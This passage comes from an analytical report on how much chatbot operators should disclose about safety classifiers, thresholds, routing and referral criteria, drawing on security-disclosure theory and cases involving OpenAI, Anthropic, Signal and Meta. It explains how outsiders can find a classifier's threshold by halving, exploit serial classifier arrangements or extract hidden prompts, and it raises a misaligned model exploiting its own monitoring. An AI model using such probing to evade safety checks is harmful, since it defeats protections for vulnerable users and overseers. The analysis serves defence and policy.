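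Publishing the architecture can also deter attackers, as a sign about cameras deters burglars, but it isn't clear that this is a benefit with a chatbot. A teenager who stops mentioning suicide to avoid an alert is no safer and may miss a chance to be referred to a crisis line.

Swire's model uses ratings of "high" and "low" instead of numbers, and the ratings can be wrong. Shostack objected in *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) that it is hard to estimate how much attackers learn, and that defenders who guess too low will make bad decisions. Swire agreed that the estimate is often hard to make. Chatbot operators are best placed to make it for their systems, since they could compare evasion attempts in their logs before and after publishing a description.

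### When testers lose as much as attackers

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued mathematically that openness helps attackers and defenders equally. He first presented the argument in 2002, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, and developed it in a later chapter, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. His argument builds on models of how software becomes more reliable as testers find and remove bugs.

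Suppose each bug *i* causes failures at a rate E_i. The chance that testers still haven't found it after *t* random tests is e^(−E_i·t). Testers tend to find the bugs that cause failures most often first, which leaves the ones that rarely do. Anderson adds up the effects of all the remaining bugs and finds that the chance of a failure on the next test is about K/t, where K depends on the software's initial quality. Doubling the amount of testing therefore halves the failure rate.

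Suppose the company hides the source code, and this makes every bug λ times harder to find. If only attackers have this difficulty, their chance of success on each attempt falls to K/(λt). But if testers had the same difficulty all along, their *t* tests were worth only t/λ. The attackers' chance is then K/(λ × t/λ), which is K/t again, because the extra bugs that testers missed offset the attackers' slower search.

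The table shows the results for 10,000 hours of testing, with K set to 1 and λ to 4 (invented figures). The last row uses the same formula for a leak that gives attackers a design the testers never had.

| Who knows the design | What the testing was worth | Average time for an attacker to find a weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Testers and attackers | 10,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
| Testers only | 10,000 hours | 40,000 hours |
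| Neither | 2,500 hours | 10,000 hours |
| Attackers only | 2,500 hours | 2,500 hours |

The defence does best when only testers know the design. An operator might say this is its situation, because its own staff test the system with full knowledge of it. Anderson replies that, for commercial software, outside testers soon matter more. A few dozen employees may work on a product for months, but tens of thousands of outsiders then try it, and their combined effort quickly outweighs the employees' even if λ is as high as 100.

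That reply is less convincing for a chatbot's safety system. ChatGPT has an enormous number of users, but hardly any test whether it detects a crisis. Missed crises mostly go unreported, as do cases where it mistakes a teenager for an adult. Useful outside testing comes mainly from researchers and groups such as Common Sense Media, who have far less time for it than the operator's staff could have. In Anderson's model, this makes secrecy more attractive, provided the staff do the testing.

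He doubted that. In his experience, evaluators paid by the vendor were often much worse at finding flaws than the hostile outsiders who attacked a product after its release. He gives the example of the security processors that banks used to protect cash machine PINs. For some 20 years nobody published an attack on them, because few people outside the payment industry paid them any attention. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

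Anderson's result also assumes that there are enough bugs for statistics to work, that they are independent and follow the same distribution, that testers find them at random, and that the company fixes each one as soon as somebody finds it. Classifiers fit most of these assumptions poorly. A classifier that misunderstands a slang expression may do so for every teenager who uses it, so its errors aren't independent. Fixing one error can also affect others, whereas Anderson's proof assumes that repairs don't introduce new bugs. The revisions in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, for example, made the system block far more often.

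It is optimistic to assume that operators will fix flaws quickly. Anderson cites a study which found that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating system the eighth time users reported them. If an operator is that slow, publication gives attackers a long time to exploit whatever outsiders have found.

Attackers need to find only one flaw, an advantage that has little to do with publication. Anderson describes a system with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker will find one of them in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours testing has only about a 0.1% chance of having found that same bug. Something similar probably holds for chatbots, because people can phrase a dangerous request or a cry for help in a practically unlimited number of ways. Hiding the architecture may slow the attacker's search, but it won't let the defender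 check every phrasing.

### What a list of layers adds

Critics of disclosure object that attackers learn from a description which layers to expect. Users can already see some layers, such as refusals and crisis banners, and a teenager with a linked account knows that parental controls are on. Users can't see whether a second classifier checks the first one's results, whether the system reads the whole conversation or a single message, or whether a person reviews it. A published architecture reveals these hidden parts and the order in which they act.

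How classifiers are arranged can matter more than how many there are. In the two-classifier arrangement that OpenAI has described, the slower model examines only the messages that the faster one has flagged. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each classifier catches 90% of dangerous messages and their errors are independent. The pair then catches 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, which is less than either would alone. If a flag from either classifier were enough, the pair would catch 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 99%. An attacker could learn from the description that a message needs to get past only one classifier. The description could also help a regulator see that the second classifier is there mainly to reduce false alarms, not to catch more dangerous messages.

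An operator that expects attackers to read its description can add independent layers of defence. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, models attackers who make a great many different attempts and can learn from the results. He finds that small increases in the number or quality of defences can make up for much larger increases in the scale of attack. For example, if three independent layers each let through 10% of attempts, about 1,000 in a million get past all three. A fourth such layer reduces that to about 100, which offsets a tenfold increase in attempts. The benefit shrinks if the layers make the same mistakes, as two classifiers trained on similar examples might.

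It is harder to estimate how much a published description speeds up an attacker. Anderson cites an estimate by Fenton and Neil that testers without the source code find bugs in mature software three to five times more slowly than testers who have it. A page about a chatbot's layers leaves out most of the detail that source code contains, so the speedup from reading it is presumably well below a factor of three, though this is a guess based on a different kind of system.

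Inside knowledge can help people find flaws in safety systems. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* reports that David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. The paper also mentions government testers who found flaws when they had access to non-public classifiers. Neither case had a comparison group working without that access, so we can't tell how much the knowledge contributed. The testers in both cases also had much more than a public description to work from.

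There is better evidence that publishing specific flaws helps attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on software flaws that were fully disclosed with attacks on flaws disclosed through a more limited process. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the target population, and it raised the risk of a first attack after a flaw was reported. A list of layers isn't a flaw, so this result can't settle whether to publish one. The result is more relevant to descriptions of how the system fails, some of which reveal specific weaknesses. Reporting that the system is less reliable in very long chats shows attackers where it is weak, while reporting that it misses 10% of crises gives them almost nothing to use.

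Parents may still need to know about such a weakness, particularly if the operator can't fix it soon. They may also need to know when reviewers work. If nobody reviews cases between midnight and 6 a.m., a teenager could take advantage of that, but a parent who doesn't know may take silence at 2 a.m. as a sign that all is well. The operator would find it hard to justify keeping quiet about a gap that large because some teenagers might exploit it.

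### Where two proposals draw the line

*Blueprints of Trust*, by staff of the software company Red Hat, proposes publishing a system's design but not its filter thresholds. It would also restrict red-team prompts and instructions for bypassing safeguards to trusted channels. Red-team prompts, which testers write to make a system fail, deserve more protection than a description of the tests because attackers can use any prompt that still works.

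An invented example in the paper shows that it is difficult to publish a system's architecture without revealing details that help attackers. Users find a way to get dangerous medical advice from a health chatbot. The operator fixes the problem and publishes a new version of its system card, with a change log that names the general type of trick and describes what the guardrail now checks for. The change log usefully shows outsiders that the operator responded, but it also gives attackers a hint about which variations to try. Publishing after the repair limits the damage only if the repair also covers those variations.

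Thresholds aren't cleanly separated from the published material either. The paper proposes generating the card automatically from sources that include the filters' configuration files, and it treats a record of threshold changes as useful evidence for audits. To address this, it proposes an internal version and a public version of the card. This seems workable, and if both versions come from the same data, an auditor who sees the internal one can also check that the public one is accurate.

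*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* distinguishes between alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, and safeguards, which catch particular violations. The paper argues that describing how a company trains its model will generally not reveal a specific weakness, but that naming a particular monitoring set-up or classifier could. Yet it also includes "What safety mitigations are in place" among the four disclosures it would prioritise because they offer large benefits at little risk. The two positions are compatible if the company describes its safeguards to the public only in general terms, such as "classifiers and human review", and gives the details to trusted third parties.

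The paper's caution applies only partly to chatbots for teenagers, because with models that companies use in-house, the attacker may be the model itself. A misaligned model with access to a company's systems could exploit a detail about its monitoring much more than a teenager could exploit a help page. The readers of disclosures about in-house models are also mostly specialists and officials, who can often get confidential access instead, which parents can't.

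An operator may also keep details secret for reasons unrelated to attackers. Swire later separated security motives from competitive ones in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*. A company might withhold its safety prompt because rivals could copy it, and Swire expected companies with monopoly power to hide more about their systems than is best for society. Anderson had seen security vendors stay silent about bugs and release fixes only when publicity forced them to. His team once gave a vendor time to fix a flaw before publishing it, and the vendor spent the whole period arguing internally about which department was to blame.

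An operator that says a detail would help attackers should be able to explain how that particular detail would help them. This is easy for a red-team prompt that still works, and fairly easy for the threshold behind a silent alert. For the list of dangers that lead to an alert, the operator would have to show that the list helps teenagers trying to avoid an alert more than it helps parents.

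## How long withheld thresholds, prompts and routing rules stay secret

Withholding a threshold protects a system only until somebody outside works it out. In the easiest case, that takes seven messages.

### Finding a threshold by halving

An email filter might score each message from 0 to 1 for how much it looks like spam, and block any message that scores above a threshold. With two decimal places, the threshold could be any of 100 values, from 0.00 to 0.99. Suppose it is 0.64, and a prober knows the score of every message they send. They start with a message that scores in the middle of the range, and see whether the filter blocks it. The result rules out about half of the possible values, and they repeat the process with the values that remain.

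| Score of the message | What the filter does | Thresholds still possible | Number left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Delivers it | 0.50 to 0.99 | 50 |
| 0.75 | Blocks it | 0.50 to 0.74 | 25 |
| 0.62 | Delivers it | 0.62 to 0.74 | 13 |
| 0.68 | Blocks it | 0.62 to 0.67 | 6 |
| 0.65 | Blocks it | 0.62 to 0.64 | 3 |
| 0.64 | Delivers it | 0.64 | 1 |

Six messages were enough in this example, and seven are enough for any threshold with two decimal places, because seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2^7 = 128 values. More decimal places add little protection, since six would allow a million possible thresholds and the prober would need at most 20 answers.

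A 128-bit encryption key is much harder to find, both because it has 2^128 possible values and because, with a good cipher, each wrong guess rules out only one of them. A computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about five trillion years on average. If each wrong guess halved the remaining possibilities, as it does for the threshold, 128 guesses would be enough.

### Why real probing is slower

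Outsiders usually can't see the filter's scores, so the sender of a blocked message doesn't know whether it scored 0.65 or 0.99. They can try a milder version, but one that seems milder to a person may not score lower.

The threshold is of little use to most people who learn it. A spammer who knows that the filter blocks everything above 0.64 still can't tell whether their own message scores 0.60 or 0.70. An operator therefore protects the filter more by hiding the scores than by hiding the threshold. But a spammer only needs one message to get through, and they can see when that happens without knowing either number, so the filter can fail even if the threshold stays secret.

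A prober also can't trust every reaction, because a language model used as a classifier may not always judge the same message the same way. If one reaction in ten is misleading and these errors are independent, the chance that all seven answers are right is 0.9^7, or about 48%. Sending each message three times and using the majority result raises this to about 82%, but takes 21 messages.

Earlier messages can also affect later results. Ash's stricter mode lasts up to five turns, so anything a prober sends during those turns tests that mode instead of the ordinary one. If a routing rule considers what a user wrote last week, the prober would need a new account for each test to keep earlier messages from affecting the result.

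Operators also change their settings, often for reasons unrelated to secrecy. In September 2025, OpenAI was sending sensitive parts of ChatGPT conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. By October, it was changing the rule to send many of these conversations to a faster model, GPT-5 Instant. Anyone who had worked out the old destination would have to work out the new one. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced a new system prompt that made another model more conversational. That change could mislead someone who was probing the system by watching for changes in tone.

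Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that, in tests before release, some of the models' responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm were worse than those of earlier models. Anthropic largely dealt with this by updating the Claude app's system prompt, while it worked on the models' training for future releases. An operator that can fix a safety problem this quickly can also quickly make a prober's findings out of date, but outsiders then have to repeat their tests too.

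### What protects the values

Limits on how many messages a user can send do little to protect a threshold if the prober knows the scores, because almost any limit allows the seven messages needed to find it. They help much more when the scores are hidden and the prober has to try hundreds of phrasings.

An operator can also look for probing in its logs. Ordinary users rarely send a long series of slightly different messages that score just above and just below a threshold, and the operator can see this pattern because it knows both the scores and the threshold. OpenAI tells developers that it acts when potentially suspicious cybersecurity activity in their traffic exceeds defined thresholds.

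Watching whole accounts makes slow probing easier to catch, but it makes false alarms worse. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for developers, describes safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as highly capable at cyberattacks. When classifiers detected suspicious activity, the system sent the traffic to a less capable model, GPT-5.2. Affected users could regain access by joining a "trusted access" programme, for which individuals could verify their identity. OpenAI acknowledged that the programme wouldn't suit everyone, and planned to check individual requests instead of whole accounts in most cases.

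Delayed answers slow the prober. If each answer took an hour, as a parent alert may, a search that needed seven answers in sequence would take seven hours. The more reliable search, which uses three copies of each message, could take no longer, because the prober can send the copies together unless the operator notices or limits them.

The strongest protection is to show the user the same thing whether or not the classifier flags the message, so that someone probing the system learns nothing about the classifier from the chat. Silent parent alerts come close to this.

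An operator could also vary the threshold at random, say between 0.60 and 0.68, so that people probing the system could learn only the range. This might be acceptable for spam filtering. With parent alerts, however, the same message from the same child could trigger an alert on Monday but not on Tuesday, which would be hard to defend to a family.

### How prompts and routing become known

Hidden system prompts often become public because users get chatbots to reveal them. A leaked prompt can reveal many rules at once, whereas probers discover a threshold step by step. A separate classifier's safety prompt is harder to obtain because the classifier doesn't write the replies users see. But staff can still leak it, and outsiders can infer some of its rules from what the system flags. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) warned that secrecy "is not a robust solution"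 because information about a classifier may leak and outsiders can often learn it from the classifier's decisions.

Routing is even harder to hide when the destination is another model, because models differ in speed and style. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had described this as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress". Later that month, subscribers noticed that ChatGPT was answering some of their messages with a model they hadn't chosen. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quoted a user who complained of "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers". Users couldn't turn the routing off, and it wasn't clear to them when a switch happened.

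Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded that the system could switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The switch applied to single messages, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, reposted Turley's statement.

OpenAI had published the basic design before the dispute began. Users objected because they were not told when individual switches happened. The boundary also seemed to have moved from acute distress to emotional conversations, which are far more common. Within weeks, by the time of Turley's statement, users had identified the model they were switched to, which appeared to be a special safety version of GPT-5. heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* noted that nobody outside OpenAI could tell how sensitive a topic had to be to trigger a switch.

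In February 2026, a user made a similar complaint in *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the forum Hacker News, writing that GPT-5.3-Codex had suddenly become much slower and felt different. The user turned on the software's logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. This matched the routing that OpenAI describes for suspected cyber activity. When OpenAI wrote that description, it had added a rerouting notice to a test version of its command-line tool and was about to extend it to other versions.

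Without logs, users can easily misread a change in behaviour. In April 2026, developers complained that Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had become less reliable. According to Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers*, Stella Laurenzo of the chipmaker AMD analysed thousands of sessions and concluded that the model had been reasoning less deeply since the start of the year. Some users also cited falling benchmark scores, but the researcher Paul Calcraft noted that these came from different sets of tests. Anthropic denied weakening models to cope with busy periods. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, pointed to changes in the interface and in how much computing Claude used on each task by default.

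The developers could tell that something was different but couldn't establish the cause from the model's behaviour. The Codex user could identify the switch because the model's name appeared in the logs. Outsiders are likely to notice a routing rule long before they can describe it correctly, and they will sometimes infer rules that don't exist.

### The dispute over invisible safeguards

The sharpest dispute of this kind began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Its 319-page system card described a new safeguard against requests for help developing the most advanced language models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the original passage. If a classifier detected such a request, Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less effective without telling the user. For requests about cybersecurity and biology,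 however, users would see that the system had switched to a weaker model.

Anthropic had named this safeguard's target, listed the kinds of technique it might use, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. At that rate, someone sending typical requests at random would need more than 3,000, on average, to trigger the safeguard once. Even then, they probably wouldn't recognise it, because they couldn't tell whether a poor answer came from the safeguard or from an ordinary mistake by the model.

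Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported a backlash within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that such "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Anthropic's terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, so the safeguard served its commercial interests as well as its stated aim of not accelerating other developers. Swire distinguishes between security and competitive reasons for secrecy, and outsiders could not tell how much each mattered here.

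Anthropic soon apologised and made the safeguard visible. Flagged requests in its apps would now go to Claude Opus 4.8, and the user would be told. Developers using the API would get a reason for the refusal. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation for hiding the safeguard at first. Anthropic said that people can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, which takes time. Invisible safeguards can have a narrower target, which had let it release the model quickly with very few false alarms. It now considered this "the wrong tradeoff".

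Secrecy can help an operator keep a safeguard narrow. If attackers can see when it acts, the operator may have to widen it to catch their next attempts, and the wider version will also catch more harmless requests. Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms after its change toward openness. Those affected would include some of the researchers who had demanded openness.

Visible false alarms are still easier to tolerate than hidden ones, because people can respond by rephrasing the request, using another tool or complaining. OpenAI asks users who want to contest repeated blocks to send the exact safety message they received, along with the time and the model, but someone whose answers had become worse without notice would have no message to send.

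Anthropic could tell users when a safeguard acts without publishing a threshold or the text of a prompt, though each notice would give probers some information. For parent alerts, an immediate notice would show a teenager which message had caused the alert. An operator could instead tell the teenager after the parent had received the alert, without identifying the message. The teenager would then know that somebody had intervened, but would learn much less about the threshold.

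### What hidden rules cost honest people

Research on strategic classification, the study of how people respond to rules used to judge them, shows that honest people may need to adapt to a rule. But the argument for hiding the rule is based on the assumption that the people who adapt are mostly those who want to cheat.

Hardt and colleagues begin with a school that has noticed that children from homes with many books do better. If it used the number of books to decide admissions, parents could buy an attic full of books that nobody reads. The paper models this as a game. One player, called Jury, publishes a classifier *f*, which gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. The other, Contestant, has features *x* and can change them to *u* at a cost *c*(*x*, *u*). Contestant chooses the *u* that maximises

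*f*(*u*) − *c*(*x*, *u*).

People gain 1 − (−1) = 2 by moving from rejection to acceptance, so they change their features if a change that would get them accepted costs less than 2.

Jury can allow for this in advance. Suppose a bank wants to lend to everyone with a true credit score of at least 60. Applicants can add up to 10 points with tricks that don't make them any likelier to repay, such as opening extra credit cards, but further points would cost them more than the loan is worth. If the bank publishes a cutoff of 60, people with true scores of 50 can get loans. If it publishes a cutoff of 70, everyone with a true score of at least 60 can reach it, and nobody else can. The bank makes no mistakes even though everyone knows the rule, but honest applicants with true scores in the 60s now have to use the tricks too.

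Hardt and colleagues developed an efficient way to learn such rules for a broad class of cost functions. They tested it on spam reviews from the Brazilian social network Apontador, where spammers lose money if they remove the links they are trying to spread. Their classifier outperformed a standard one even when there was only a little gaming. But they proved that, for general cost functions, even finding a nearly optimal rule can be computationally intractable. They also acknowledged that some classifiers may need secrecy to perform well.

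Now suppose the bank keeps the cutoff of 70 but hides it. Applicants have to guess it from their friends' results. The names and numbers below are invented.

| Applicant | True score | Guess at the cutoff | If the bank publishes 70 | If the bank hides 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 74 | 72 | Changes nothing, gets the loan | Changes nothing, gets the loan |
| Dev | 67 | 71 | Rises to 70, gets the loan | Rises to 71, gets the loan |
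| Ben | 64 | 66 | Rises to 70, gets the loan | Rises to 66, gets no loan |
| Chloe | 62 | 75 | Rises to 70, gets the loan | Gives up, gets no loan |
| Eli | 55 | 64 | Can't reach 70, gets no loan | Rises to 64, gets no loan |

Secrecy has not stopped any unqualified applicant here, because Eli fails either way. But it has kept Ben and Chloe from getting loans they should have received. Ben stopped his efforts too soon, and Chloe wrongly thought the effort would be wasted. The bank's error rate has risen from 0 in 5 to 2 in 5.

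Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call this difference the price of opacity. If *f̂* is the rule that people think the bank uses, the price is

err(*f*, *f̂*) − err(*f*, *f*),

where the first term is the error rate when people respond to their guess and the second is the error rate when they respond to the true rule. A positive price means that the bank would make fewer mistakes if it published its rule.

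The team tested this with 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, a website where people lend money to each other. It used a classifier designed to withstand gaming and simulated applicants who inferred the rule from other people's results. When applicants saw few examples, hiding the rule lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points. The loss was still about 4 points when each applicant saw 4,096 examples. With few examples, the classifier rejected roughly half of the qualified applicants it would have approved if the rule had been public.

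Small errors in people's guesses can cause many wrong decisions. People who adapt tend to move just far enough to pass, so if they slightly underestimate the cutoff, they all end up just short of it. In a simulation with a simpler population, people's guesses were nearly right after about 30 examples, but the price of opacity stayed at around 30 percentage points.

Secrecy also disadvantages some people more than others. In Prosper's data, which included a social network, applicants with few connections had fewer results to learn from. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes related research on groups whose members may see results only from people like themselves, which can lead to unfair differences between the groups. Something similar could happen with a chatbot if some teenagers have friends who swap tips about its rules and others don't.

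These results don't show that operators should always publish their rules. In the invented example, the bank hid a cutoff that it had raised because it expected people to game it. If secrecy stopped everybody from adapting, the bank could use a hidden cutoff of 60 and make no mistakes. The price of opacity can be negative, because people's wrong guesses sometimes cancel the classifier's errors. Ghalme and colleagues also show that an operator can learn a good rule if it can predict how people will respond to what they believe. Their criticism applies to an operator that hides its rule and still assumes people will respond as if they knew it.

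In the lending example, a raised cutoff works because the extra points are too expensive for unqualified applicants, but a teenager can reword a message with almost no effort. If the exact rule behind a parent alert were public, an operator couldn't rely on that effort to deter teenagers from avoiding it. Some signals are harder to change. OpenAI's age model uses both the age a user states, which anyone can easily misreport, and how long the account has existed, which a user can't alter at will. Disclosing the use of the second signal gives less help to someone trying to evade the model.

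Honest chatbot users also need different information from honest borrowers. Ben could have used the number 70 because he knew his own score. A student writing an essay about suicide in *Hamlet* doesn't know how a classifier scores each sentence, so a threshold of 0.64 wouldn't help them avoid a false alarm. They could use a statement that discussing suicide in literature doesn't by itself trigger an alert. An operator can publish that statement, provided it is true, and keep the threshold secret.

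### Signal's private spam defence

The messaging app Signal faced a similar choice in 2021. It publishes the source code of its apps and servers, and its encryption is designed to remain secure even if everybody knows how it works. But as the app became more popular, it attracted more spam. In *Improving first impressions on Signal*, a post on Signal's blog, jimio (2021) explained that the code of its new spam defence would stay private because spammers would read it and adjust their tactics, and Signal had no permanent solution to spam that could withstand this.

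The post still describes much of the architecture. When someone reports a message as spam, their device sends Signal the sender's phone number and an anonymous message identifier, but not the message. If users repeatedly report an account, or its traffic looks automated, Signal can block further messages from it until the sender completes a test meant to show that they are human. Exceeding a set number of requests to the server can also lead to such a test, but Signal doesn't give the number in the post. It promised to keep the private part as small as possible and to publish the interfaces between it and the rest of the software.

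Signal's choice is easier to defend than the same choice would be for a chatbot. Messages are encrypted on users' phones with code that outsiders can inspect, so the privacy of what people write doesn't depend on the unpublished spam code. A chatbot's classifier has to read the conversation, and publishing the architecture around it doesn't limit what it can be set to look for through a hidden prompt. The consequences of mistakes also differ. A Signal user who is wrongly flagged sees the test and can usually complete it and carry on. If a chatbot's hidden threshold is too high, a teenager in danger and their parents may see nothing unusual.

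## What withheld values can hide from oversight

When an operator sets the threshold for a parent alert, it decides how many false alarms it will accept to catch one more crisis. Suppose a classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, so that a score of 0.2 means a 20% chance of a real crisis. If a miss does harm *M* and a false alarm does harm *F*, sending an alert at probability *p* is the better choice when

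*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*,

which is true whenever *p* is above *F* / (*F* + *M*). An operator that considers the two errors equally bad would choose a threshold of 0.5. One that considers a miss nine times as bad would choose 0.1, and one that considers it 99 times as bad would choose 0.01. Real scores may not be accurate probabilities, and an operator may never do this calculation, but its threshold still implies how much worse it considers one error than the other.

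A setting, such as a threshold, can be both a security detail and a policy choice. It is a security detail to the extent that publishing it would help someone get past the safeguard, and a policy choice to the extent that it determines who gets help, whose privacy the operator gives up or how a chatbot may treat a child. An operator that withholds such a setting for security reasons also keeps a policy secret.

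### Police referrals before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier but had not told the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that an automated system had detected the account. Human reviewers had then considered whether to ban it and whether to report it. They had found no "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold for a referral. By "threshold" O'Leary meant a standard that people apply, not a classifier score.

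About a dozen OpenAI staff debated whether to call the police about the case, according to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026) reports that the shooter later described the banned conversations to ChatGPT from a second account. Those conversations concerned an attack on a famous real shopping mall, with the user as the perpetrator, but the shooter claimed the scenario was not real.

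The dispute went beyond this account. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, also based on the Journal's reporting, describes a summer 2025 meeting where staff used about 10 cases to work out when to report users. Investigators wanted to notify the authorities far more often than the 15 to 30 times a year then typical, while the legal team wanted to give users more privacy. The company also said that police who turn up unannounced can distress a young person and their family.

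OpenAI reported a student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning a school shooting, but not a teenager in Texas who role-played shooting his classmates and uploaded a map of his school. As far as employees know, the Texas teenager has not attacked anyone.

OpenAI's staff were arguing about how much privacy to give up for safety. The company could have told the public that it made 15 to 30 referrals a year, and why it made so few, without helping anybody plan an attack. Its detailed criteria are harder to publish, because someone could use them to stay below the threshold for referral.

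#### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible "several months ago", because a user planning violence may not mention the target, means and timing. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account. *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that Global News asked the company exactly when it had made the change and got no answer.

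O'Leary wrote 16 days after the shooting, so if OpenAI had changed its criteria several months before the letter, the new criteria were in place before the attack and OpenAI could have rechecked accounts it had already banned. It isn't clear whether it did. CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026) reported in March that OpenAI had been asked to review previously flagged cases to make sure the right ones reached the police. A dated list of changes, even one without the criteria, would have let outsiders raise this question much earlier.

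OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the safety architecture for violent conversations. Classifiers and other tools flag an account, trained staff read the conversation in context, and the most serious cases go to a deeper investigation that uses "structured criteria". OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The document gives no figures for any of these steps.

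That wording is very close to the standard behind the 2025 decision, which a spokesperson had described as a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, Castanet reported. Yet OpenAI now refers many more cases. On 30 October, the company disclosed that it had made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). At that rate, it would make more than 800 a year, more than 26 times the earlier 15 to 30.

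The more flexible criteria probably explain part of the increase, but OpenAI may also have had more users, detected more cases or counted referrals differently. Rijo notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't say how many referrals led to arrests. Still, the two published descriptions of the standard were nearly identical while the numbers of referrals were very different, so people could learn little from the descriptions about how often OpenAI would call the police.

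More referrals are not necessarily better. OpenAI linked to a news report about a Brazilian farmer whom police arrested after the company passed on information about him. According to Rijo's account of that report, the farmer was accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. The authorities held him for 54 days before releasing him with an electronic tag. His lawyer says he is not guilty and that OpenAI gave investigators only his side of the conversation. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, told CityNews that any such system will produce false alarms. He recalled that automated searches for child abuse images had caught parents who photographed their child in the bath. He also argued that society has a right to regulate these decisions rather than leave them to companies.

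#### What officials could find out

Evan Solomon, the Canadian AI minister, had little information to judge the decision with. Western Standard's *OpenAI launches teen ChatGPT safeguards months after Tumbler Ridge scrutiny* quotes him as saying that "internal review alone is not sufficient when public safety is at stake." After O'Leary's letter, Solomon said he had not yet seen a detailed plan for carrying out its promises. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reported that OpenAI had not shared the shooter's conversations with the Canadian government at that time. When Mother Jones described some of them seven months later, Solomon's office said he had not known about those specific conversations, according to CityNews' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026).

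British Columbia sued OpenAI on 21 September 2026. The province is seeking damages and a court order to change how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). OpenAI responded that it remained committed to working with governments and the police. It later failed to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat logs secret, Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* reported.

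OpenAI has been more open about a related policy. It said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because of the private nature of ChatGPT conversations, according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed 'Dangerous'*. Parents, doctors and civil liberties groups can debate that choice without knowing any of the thresholds.

### Meta's rules for chats with children

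Meta's chatbot rules for minors are a much clearer example of a secret with little security value. In August 2025, Reuters published an investigation of an internal document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The rules allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversations, according to Dawn's *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), a reprint of the Reuters story. They also allowed one to describe a child's body as "a work of art". eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed 'Romantic or Sensual' Chats With Children* adds that outputs classed as acceptable were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

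Meta's legal, policy and engineering teams and its chief ethicist had approved the document, according to Fudzilla's *Meta's AI rules allowed bots to flirt with kids* (2025). The company confirmed that it was authentic, and a spokesperson called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies. But Computing's *Meta's AI guidelines allowed chatbots to engage in sexualised chats with minors* reported that Meta changed those parts only after Reuters had raised concerns.

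The spokesperson's explanation is hard to reconcile with the list of people who had approved the rules. If the examples contradicted Meta's policies, several departments had failed to notice, and outsiders couldn't have pointed this out because they had never seen the document.

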